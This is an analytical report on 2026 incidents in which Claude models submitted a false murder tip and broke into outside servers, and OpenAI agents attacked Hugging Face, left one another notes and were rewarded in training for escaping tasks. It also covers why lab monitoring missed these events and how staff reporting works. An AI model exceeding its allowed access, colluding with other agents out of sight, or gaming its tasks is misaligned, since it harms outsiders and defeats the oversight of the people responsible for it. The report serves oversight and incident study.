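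The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on October 9 along with other unintended actions. In some of these, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or worked around restrictions to reach paid data. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

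Anthropic had been searching its logs since July, but the most likely reason for the delay is that the earlier searches were for something else. Its first review covered only cybersecurity evaluations and found three break-ins. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a testing partner, that left the test environment connected to the internet.

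A second review, which Anthropic described on September 1, covered all kinds of internal evaluation, but only of unreleased models. It looked for models escaping their sandboxes or exploiting badly configured ones. Neither review would have caught the false tip, because Haiku 4.5 was already released, was not taking a cybersecurity test and was supposed to be online.

More searching of the same kind would not have helped much. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later scan that brought the number of known break-ins to four. At a minute per transcript, one person would need about 915 years to read all 481 million, so a lab has to rely on software that looks for specified behaviour. A random sample would almost certainly miss something as rare as a false police report.

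A better search would have listed every action that changed something outside the company. A form submission leaves a recognisable trace whether or not the model meant harm, and a test like this one should produce few enough such actions for software to sort and people to check.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that over the summer Anthropic had already halted external cyber evaluations of pre-release models, briefly stopped its in-house tests of them and temporarily paused some training. In October, it went further and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This blunt measure makes web-browsing agents harder to test realistically, but it protects outsiders even from behaviour that Anthropic's monitors aren't designed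 to detect.

### Comparing the two delays

| | OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Action began | July 11 | July 18 |
| Company noticed a problem | July 19 | September 28 |
| Company told the public | July 21 | October 9 |
| Days before it noticed | 8 | 72 |
| Days from noticing to disclosure | 2 | 11 |

OpenAI's shorter delays don't show that it had better monitoring, because its agents' activity was very conspicuous over several days and their victim had already gone public. Anthropic's model submitted one form, which ended up in a spam folder. Less noticeable incidents like that are a better test of a lab's own checks, because outsiders are unlikely to complain.

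Anthropic's main weakness was in detecting problems, so broader searches and better-designed tests should help. OpenAI needed clearer rules on escalation and executives who would accept a delay, because people there had already seen the problem and more monitoring would have given them more alerts to explain away.

Both comparisons depend on what the companies chose to disclose. Anthropic's staff may also have seen early signs that the company has not mentioned. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the signals it missed, because a vaguer account would have made it look better.

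### Judging the decisions without hindsight

Hindsight bias makes the warning signs seem more obvious than they were at the time, and it affects judgments of some of the three OpenAI decisions more than others.

The team in late May has the best excuse, at least for the message board, because researchers often see agents do strange things and most of them lead nowhere. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's cautious statement that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That is fair, but OpenAI has not published how many similar signals its staff saw that spring and correctly ignored. They should have looked harder at this one if there were only two others, but missing it among 2,000 would be much easier to forgive.

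The June 27 decision is harder to defend because stopping would have cost little. Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-day pause costs $200,000 in staff time and idle chips, and a break-in at another company does $20 million of damage. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1%. The responders knew that agents were moving through the internal network by an unintended route, so a 1% chance of something worse was a reasonable guess.

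Restarting the tests on July 7 looks like the worst of the three, even without hindsight. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over an internal service and controlled it for more than a week. The responders had closed the holes they knew about in about two days, but they did not yet understand what the agents had been doing together. Waiting another week would have delayed some test results.

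The employees wrote their emails before the attack, so hindsight did not shape what they said. But the emails are a selective record, because people remember the warnings that came true. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and the New York Times does not report the ones about tests that went fine.

OpenAI could test its own judgement fairly easily by mixing the file as it stood on June 27 with a few dozen alerts that came to nothing, then asking experienced responders from other companies which tests they would have stopped. If most of them would have let the ExploitGym run continue, the whole profession needs to change its habits, whereas if most would have stopped it, the problem is specific to OpenAI.

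### Logging incidents and finding their causes

METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigation would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes address the cause.

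METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. The researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

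A shared log might have changed what happened at OpenAI. The sighting in late May, the June alert and the July outage all involved agents misusing Artifactory. Anyone who searched the log for "Artifactory" on July 5 would have found the May and June incidents, if the staff involved had recorded them.

Signals considered together are much stronger evidence than the same signals seen in isolation. Suppose 1% of odd reports about agents point to a serious, coordinated problem, and each of these three signals is five times as likely when there is such a problem as when there isn't. One signal raises the chance of a problem to about 5%, two raise it to 20%, and all three raise it to 56%. The three were not fully independent, so the true rise would be smaller. But someone who has seen only one signal will reasonably let it go, and most people at OpenAI may have seen only one.

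OpenAI's public report on the incident includes much of what METR asks for. It identifies the models and the missing safeguards, and traces some of the behaviour to training, where agents sometimes earned rewards for breaking out of the intended task. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

The test itself was another cause. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks before a test is ordinary quality control, and it might have prevented much of the trouble.

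杨 puts the number of incidents involving OpenAI's systems at more than ten, including attempts to break into US government websites and cases of made-up data. A detailed report on one incident does not replace a running record of all incidents, including minor ones, and OpenAI's action plan does not commit to publishing such a record. Companies have a reason to avoid publishing one, because the company that looks hardest for incidents will report the most and appear the least safe. A common reporting standard for all labs would reduce that disincentive.

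The biggest gap is in explaining why OpenAI's staff made the decisions they did. OpenAI says very little about this, though it explains in detail how its agents moved from one system to the next. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), does not fill the gap. It is a study of the agents, conducted over six days on site, and covers June 26 to July 13, which leaves out both the sighting in late May and the response on July 19. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

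An incident log should therefore record human decisions as well as what the agents did. For June 27, it would name the person who decided to let the test continue, the reason they gave, and everyone they told. Staff would feel blamed by such entries unless the company used them mainly to fix its procedures, and if they expected punishment, they would write as little as possible. They would hold back in interviews with investigators for the same reason. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, that autumn. According to their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell anyone.

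## What happens to staff who speak up?

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Neither side has published enough to settle the matter, so the remaining staff have to guess how risky it is to raise a concern.

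### The dismissals at OpenAI

All three worked on how well people can check what OpenAI's models are doing. Korbak had studied why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), they had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

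The trouble seems to have started with a September 1 article in The Information about a technique behind Astra that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research.

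The security team reportedly found that Korbak and Balesni had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. This is weak evidence of a leak, because many people use the setting for ordinary privacy. It would also have deleted any evidence that the conversations were innocent. Greenblatt was one of the outsiders OpenAI had invited to study the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak and Balesni had a legitimate reason to talk to him. But the invitation presumably did not cover the design of an unreleased model, and people who handle secrets this valuable should expect questions if they discuss work in disappearing messages.

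In an October 9 statement about firing safety researchers, OpenAI said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not specify them (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

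The three have been more specific on social media and in a four-page letter they published on October 8. The table lists the reasons they say they heard or inferred, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

| | Reason for the dismissal, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
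| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, clicked by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, coordinated with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak says OpenAI told him its reason for removing him but never put it in writing. By his account, OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

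Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they describe as overseeing safety at the company. They deny being the source of the Astra article and say it damaged their own work on limits that several companies might accept. They also mention a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo. They write that nobody raised it with them before the dismissals, so they had no chance to answer it.

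Much of the letter is about the people still at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues fear that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work in ways that were normal a month earlier. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. Their account of the mood is plausible, but people who have just lost their jobs are unlikely to be neutral about it. OpenAI has published no staff survey that would confirm or contradict their account.

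### Breach of confidentiality or retaliation?

The public does not know what information the three allegedly shared, with whom, or which rule they are said to have broken. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. In a letter of October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to provide these details by November 13, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

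The most useful evidence would be the shared material and the written rules in force at the time. OpenAI has a very strong case if Korbak sent Greenblatt a description of Astra's design, but a weak one if he sent notes on the investigation that OpenAI had asked him to support, before the relevant rules existed. Dated copies of the policies would show whether they were clear, as OpenAI says, or unfinished, as Korbak says.

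OpenAI's treatment of other staff would be better evidence of its motives. Suppose security had checked everyone who knew about Astra's design and found ten people with similar chats. If OpenAI dismissed all ten, including seven who had never criticised it, retaliation would look unlikely. If it dismissed only the three who had campaigned for outside scrutiny, retaliation would look much more likely, because a random choice of three people would have only a 1 in 120 chance of picking them. The lawmakers asked whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, but they could also have asked whether it kept anyone who had done the same things as the dismissed staff without raising such concerns.

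An inquiry that began with a press leak and reached these three through access records would support OpenAI's account, but one that began with their names would not. It would also help to know whether the company has given the same reasons throughout. Korbak says someone at OpenAI blamed his communication with METR, but the company did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini. The two accounts may be compatible if OpenAI objected to how he sent something rather than to whom he sent it, but the company would need to explain that.

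Even if an employee broke a rule, punishing them could still be retaliation, because a company can enforce a neglected rule against somebody it already wants to remove. Wang's case shows how this could happen. A company could fairly dismiss someone for deliberately opening an executive's email. But if IT has a record of her asking it to remove her access, and the executive received her message within minutes, most employers would fix the access and take no further action.

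### Why a lab needs to keep secrets

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting employees who disclose information to private outside groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three employees. His general point is reasonable, because a safety organisation can have poor security, and an employee who thinks a disclosure is harmless may be wrong about what a rival could learn from it.

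OpenAI also had recent reason to be nervous. The Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals came weeks after an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company in that position would be careless to ignore a suspected leak of a model's design.

Confidentiality can help internal oversight. If a lab cannot trust its staff to keep technical secrets, it will share them with fewer people, and fewer will be able to spot a bad practice. Staff who want to see more of one another's work therefore have good reason to want real leaks punished, but they also need to be able to tell that a punishment was for a leak rather than for speaking up.

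Safety work with outsiders requires some sharing, which makes the boundary harder to draw. A lab could set up a small clearance desk that tells employees within a day whether they may send a document to a named outsider. A record of each answer would let employees prove they had permission and let the company prove a breach if someone went ahead after a refusal. Balesni says he did something similar by checking informally with his managers. If those conversations left no record, each side can now remember them differently.

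### Similar disputes in 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The detailed account of his firing is his own, as thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8*. Outsiders could suspect another motive because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman.

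The following month, Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, which required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms and would remove them from its exit papers. The terms had also affected current staff, since most people expect to leave a company eventually and shares made up a large part of staff pay.

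In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. The criticism was fair, but people who feel bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly be expected to publish specifics.

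In the summer of 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work). He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish.

None of this shows that OpenAI was wrong in 2026. But employees who remember 2024 will probably give it less benefit of the doubt, and a brief statement about "clear policies" will reassure them less than it would at a company with no such history.

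### How one dismissal affects everyone else

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back legitimate speech because they expect to be punished for it. This can happen without any threats, because employees judge what would happen to them by what happened to a colleague.

Suppose an employee thinks there is a 5% chance that her company punishes people for raising concerns. If it does, she thinks she would have a 20% chance of losing her job for reporting one; if it doesn't, a 1% chance. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2%. Then the company dismisses three safety researchers without saying exactly what they did. She now thinks there is a 50% chance that it punishes people for raising concerns, so her estimate rises to 10.5%, even though the company's treatment of such people may not have changed.

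Now suppose that staff notice 100 problems a year, each seen by one person, and that the highest risk of dismissal these people would accept is spread evenly between 0% and 20%. They report about 90 of the problems if they perceive a 2% risk, but only about 48 if they perceive a 10.5% risk. Three dismissals have then stopped about 42 uninvolved people from reporting, and about 52 problems still exist but go unreported.

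Vague reasons for a firing make this worse. If the company published evidence that lowered the employee's suspicion to 10%, her estimated risk would fall to 2.9% and staff would report about 85 problems. A company that fired people for a real breach therefore has a strong reason to explain it, as far as privacy and employment law allow. Korbak and colleagues similarly write that everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is".

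In this example, fear stops people from making the reports they feel least strongly about. These reports matter because early signs of serious trouble often look minor. Few people, for instance, would have risked their careers to report that OpenAI's agents had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software service.

Fear also probably won't affect all staff equally. An engineer who never speaks to outsiders may feel safe. A safety researcher who talks to METR every week is more likely to be afraid, having just watched METR's technical contact leave with a security guard, and that researcher's reports are probably among the best informed the company receives.

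### What fewer reports can mean

If reports fall from 90 a year to 48, a board can't tell from the count alone whether staff are frightened or the company has become much safer. Staff may be reporting 48% of 100 problems, or 90% of about 53. Executives will naturally prefer to believe that the company is safer.

A lab can check whether a fall in reports means fewer problems or more staff keeping quiet by looking at problems that came to light by some other route. Suppose AI monitors and audits turn up 40 problems that staff had also seen. If staff had reported 36 of them, the reporting channel is still working and there are fewer problems. If they had reported only 19, people are keeping quiet. OpenAI has made the reverse comparison, checking whether its monitor caught what employees had reported, and could use the same records for this one.

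A rising share of anonymous reports also suggests fear, as does a growing number of staff seeking advice outside the company. Public petitions are a rough gauge. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed one called Pacing the Frontier before the dismissals. If a similar petition attracted only 60 names now, fear would be one obvious explanation, though people might also have changed their minds or grown tired of petitions.

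Small numbers of reports are hard to interpret. A lab that receives 20 reports in an average year could get from about 12 to 29 through chance alone, so a fall to 15 means very little. A lab that publishes only its total can also look safer by frightening staff out of reporting. Any published figure should therefore come with the share of problems found by other means that someone had already reported.

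### How logs can identify a reporter

A lab could search its change log to identify an engineer who anonymously reported an edited safety test. The same kind of search can identify the person behind almost any anonymous report.

A lab may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report. Suppose a lab with 3,300 employees receives one that mentions a failed test and a remark from a meeting. The access log shows that 40 people opened the test result. Twelve of them were at the meeting, and three of those twelve were away from their desks when the report arrived. In principle, twelve yes-or-no facts can single out one person among 4,096 if each fact halves the remaining group. The lab could also use a language model to compare the report's style with years of company chat messages.

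After a leak, security staff have a legitimate reason to check who opened a file before the article appeared. Almost the same search, for who opened a file before a complaint arrived, could help identify the employee who complained. An AI monitor that flags unusual access could also expose someone who reported a concern by accident.

Nothing published shows that OpenAI has used access logs to identify someone who used its internal channel. According to published accounts of the September inquiry, security staff looked at personal phones. Employees can still worry about a search of the logs without proof that one has happened, and asking their colleagues to unlock their phones will have made one easier to imagine.

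A resentful manager who tries to find out who made a report can also blame the wrong person. If the manager narrows the list to three people and picks one at random, the guess is wrong two times in three. An employee then suffers for a report they never made, and their teammates learn that staying silent doesn't protect them either.

Logs can also help staff who speak up. If the company says that someone downloaded secret files, a complete and tamper-proof record could show that they didn't. Wang's account depends on email logs and IT requests that only OpenAI holds. Labs should therefore focus on controlling who may search their records rather than on keeping fewer of them.

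### Independent custody and independent investigators

One safeguard is to keep the logs from people who might want to misuse them. A small team outside research, security and personnel would hold the logs and answer to someone other than the executives who run those departments. AI monitors could still read everything, but with codes in place of names. To learn the name behind a code, an investigator would need a written reason and approval from two people, one of them from outside management.

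The custodians would also need to know which subjects have open reports, so they can stop a search likely to reveal a reporter. They should not give security staff a list of protected files, because the list would reveal that somebody had complained. It would be safer for the custodians to check every request for a name and refuse some without explaining why.

This would slow down investigations of theft, where an hour can matter. A lab could allow immediate searches in an emergency and have the custodians review each one the next day. An executive could still abuse the exception, but doing so would leave a record.

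The staff who receive reports can further reduce the risk that a reporter is identified. They can rewrite a complaint to remove phrases or details that only a few people would know, and ask for a whole month of test logs instead of the one entry they need. Managers would then know that someone is looking into testing, but not which night or test prompted the request.

Investigators also need to be independent. OpenAI's policy already provides for a conflict-of-interest check when an employee accuses someone of misconduct. A similar check would be valuable when the company accuses an employee who recently raised a safety concern. The investigator should not report to the manager whose decisions the employee criticised. They should give the employee the specific allegations before anyone decides on dismissal, and find out how the company treated others who did the same thing. If OpenAI had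 done this and published a summary, much of the argument over the three researchers might never have started.

The company would need only three or four such reviews a year if 5% of its 3,300 employees raised a concern each year and 2% of those later faced dismissal for misconduct. During a review, it can protect its secrets by suspending the employee's access while still paying them in full. Some employees who expect to lose their jobs might raise a concern just to delay dismissal, but a few weeks' pay is a minor expense for a company of this size.

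### Resigning and going to the press

Staff who don't trust internal reporting channels can leave. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that by early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

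A company can't easily dismiss a resignation as attention-seeking, because the person gives up a well-paid job. But a resignation also removes someone who could have noticed the next problem. On October 8, the day the three researchers published their letter, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. If each person has a 3% chance of reporting a bad practice, as assumed earlier, cutting a project from ten people to five lowers the chance that anyone reports it from 26% to 14%. The actual drop is probably larger, because the people who leave on principle are likely the ones who would have reported something.

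Others stay and talk to journalists. In November, Mills's sources discussed unreleased models less than two months after OpenAI dismissed three people over sensitive information. Fear had not stopped everyone from speaking, though it may have encouraged some to speak anonymously to a reporter instead of openly to a manager. Several told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

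These interviews are only weak evidence that the reporting channels failed, because some of the sources may also have used those channels. Part of the disagreement was also about whether to train new models at all. A compliance team can establish whether someone skipped a test, but it has no authority to stop the company from building its main product.

At least one warning got further through the press than through internal channels. OpenAI's executives had not acted on the two employees' emails about poor monitoring during tests, but the House Democrats took them up after the New York Times reported them. In their October letter, they complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter on August 31.

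Those emails were useful because they were specific. Most public warnings from lab staff are much vaguer, since the details that would let an outsider judge them are usually the ones that could get the employee fired. Readers of Mills's article learn that many insiders are worried, but they could not use it to find and fix a faulty test. An employee reporting inside the company can hand over the log entry, the date and the name of the run, but only if they believe they will keep their job.

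## What do reporting and monitoring systems in other fields show?

Pilots who report flying too low are admitting to a mistake for which they could lose their licence. American aviation has run a reporting system designed around this risk for 50 years. Hospitals, large companies and the military have also tried to get people to report problems, or to catch the ones nobody reports. Some studies of these efforts draw on thousands of cases, while AI labs have disclosed only a handful.

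### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

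The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. The programme received no reports in its first six months, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, and the airline pilots' union told the FAA that somebody else had to receive them. In April 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving reports with FAA funding. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) averaged about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023.

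The jump from zero is good evidence that pilots had not trusted the first programme, but it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to NASA. A senior FAA official had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system handles a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and staff group it with any others about the same event. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. Staff then remove everything that identifies the reporter, return the strip of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. In the public database, "Airport ZZZ" replaces the airport's real name. If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, but it can't order them to act.

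The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was accidental, they had no other violation in the previous five years and they filed the report within ten days. This immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence. Because of the ten-day limit, pilots often have to decide whether to report before they know if anyone else noticed. Immunity can't be the only motive for reporting, though, since about 42% of reports involve no broken rule.

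A lab could copy much of this for honest mistakes, for example by promising not to discipline an engineer who accidentally leaves a permission open and reports it within ten days. That would probably bring in more reports of careless practice. But pilots get their immunity from a regulator, while AI staff mostly fear their employer, so the promise would have to come from the lab. Some airlines run their own reporting programmes under an agreement with the pilots' union and the FAA, which presumably makes it harder for the airline to break its promise. AI labs have no equivalent agreement.

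Sending reports outside the company would be even harder. A report about a training run might reveal part of the training method, and an organisation that received reports from every lab would be a valuable target for spies. Removing names would also protect people less than it does in aviation, where "Airport ZZZ" could be any of hundreds of airports. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual test might identify both the company and the team.

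NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that when reports stay inside each company, companies may suppress those that make them look bad, and the rest of the industry can't learn from any of them. For example, about eight weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, its staff had seen agents leaving one another notes. A two-line warning to check for this would have revealed no trade secrets, and every other lab could have acted on it the same day.

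### Why report counts can't measure safety

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, but the FAA advises against treating changes in the number as evidence of changes in safety. Nobody verifies most of the reports, even senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence, and many people who see a problem never file. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, almost certainly because the pandemic grounded many flights. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes NASA welcoming the 2023 increase as a good sign. It may have been one, but the 2023 total was slightly below that of 2019, according to NASA's own figures.

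NASA also can't count the accidents that its system has prevented, and calls the number "unknowable". The best evidence for the system is therefore a long list of individual fixes. For example, pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were shining blinding light into cockpits. NASA issued an alert, and the mirrors were eventually repositioned. NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. Finding the important reports doesn't take a large staff, since ASRS had only 28 full- and part-time staff around the time it was receiving 94,302 reports a year.

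Counts of reported errors can badly mislead. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared drug errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson expected better-led units to have fewer errors, but the rate of detected errors was higher where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

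Edmondson argues that the detected rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She brought in a second researcher, who studied the units through interviews and observation without knowing her findings. In the two units with the most reported errors, nurses described mistakes as natural and normal to document. Other units were more punitive. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse who had made a mistake: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

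A unit that files ten times as many error reports as another can still make fewer errors. For example, a unit that makes 60 errors and reports half of them records 30, while a unit that makes 100 and reports 3% records three and looks far safer.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody assigned the managers at random, so something else about the well-led units might explain the result. The second researcher's interviews make Edmondson's explanation much more convincing, because the interviewer did not know what pattern to look for. But the study doesn't establish that the open units were safer, which would require knowing how many errors each unit really made.

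An AI lab should therefore never reward a manager for receiving few reports. It should also look at teams separately, because Edmondson found these differences within small work groups, typically of 4 to 20 people. A company-wide survey could give excellent results while the eight people who run one safety test are afraid of their manager.

Drug errors are easier to recognise than many problems at an AI lab. A nurse can compare the dose with the prescription, but two good researchers may disagree about whether an agent's odd behaviour is worth reporting. If staff don't know what counts as a problem, a list of examples may increase reporting more than a kinder manager would.

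### The warnings before a midair collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated. Warnings about helicopters and airplanes flying too close together had accumulated for years in several reporting systems.

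Airline pilots used one of these systems to file about 18 reports a year of close calls with helicopters near the airport. Tracking data for much of the same period show about 390 encounters a month in which an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, though many of these were probably harmless. Over 39 months, 85 encounters, or about 26 a year, were closer than 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically (Michigan Public, 2025). Eighteen reports a year is equivalent to 0.4% of the close encounters or 69% of the very close ones. Without the tracking data, nobody could have known which kind of problem the reports represented or how common it was.

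The tracking data were available before the crash, but people did little with them. An automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport over three years, ending a few months after the crash. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, because the reviewers were largely checking whether anyone had broken a rule. A lab's reviewers could easily miss harm in the same way when an agent does something no rule forbids, such as submitting a false murder tip.

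The tower's own controllers had identified the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route, and they repeated the proposal in later years. Senior FAA managers did not adopt it, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on pilots' charts, but the agency refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground. Like the emails to OpenAI's executives, the controllers' warnings reached people with the authority to act.

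Fear was part of the problem at the FAA. Some staff were willing to speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* quotes an NTSB investigator as saying that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". But the tower's controllers said they were comfortable filing reports, and had filed about 40 a year.

The Army's pilots also said they felt free to raise concerns, yet the brigade's pilots submitted no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Investigators did not find out why, and recommended that the Army survey its helicopter pilots. Earlier research suggests that pilots fail to report because filing takes effort, they fear the consequences, or they doubt anything will change. An AI lab that removes the fear may therefore still get very few reports. It should also measure how long its form takes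 to fill in, and tell staff what it fixed because of earlier reports.

Homendy's account also strengthens the case for logging people's decisions and their reasons. Until the tower dropped the requirement in 2023, supervisors had to write down when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and airplanes. On the night of the crash, one controller was doing both jobs and had as many as 12 aircraft to handle, although enough staff were present to split the work. The NTSB concluded that removing the requirement had made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. Having to write one sentence before letting a flagged test continue might similarly prompt lab staff to consider the risk, and it would take almost no time.

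Labs that rely on AI monitors could have the same problems as the tower's collision alarm. Based on a study of 607 alerts at 22 air traffic facilities, an estimated 81% to 87% of alerts are nuisances, and the NTSB worries that this many nuisance alerts desensitise controllers. In this crash, the controller responded about six seconds after the alarm began, so there is little sign that he ignored it. But the system displayed urgent and trivial conflicts in the same way, so he had to judge the severity himself while talking to other aircraft. The NTSB recommended alerts that indicate how serious a conflict is.

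The danger near the airport lasted for more than a decade, which gave people years to collect evidence. An AI lab may replace a model, its tests and its monitors within months. If the lab waits for as much evidence as the FAA had, the system that produced the evidence may no longer exist, so labs have to act on weaker evidence.

### Company hotlines and fraud

The largest study of internal reporting supports Edmondson's point about counts. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports made through internal systems at more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose platform Anthropic uses for its reporting channel.

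According to the researchers' summary, published by NAVEX, companies that used their reporting systems one standard deviation more than average had 6.9% fewer lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. If use follows a bell curve, such a company uses its system more than about 84% of companies do. Many executive teams had told compliance officers that their goal was zero reports, which a company can easily achieve by not telling staff that the system exists.

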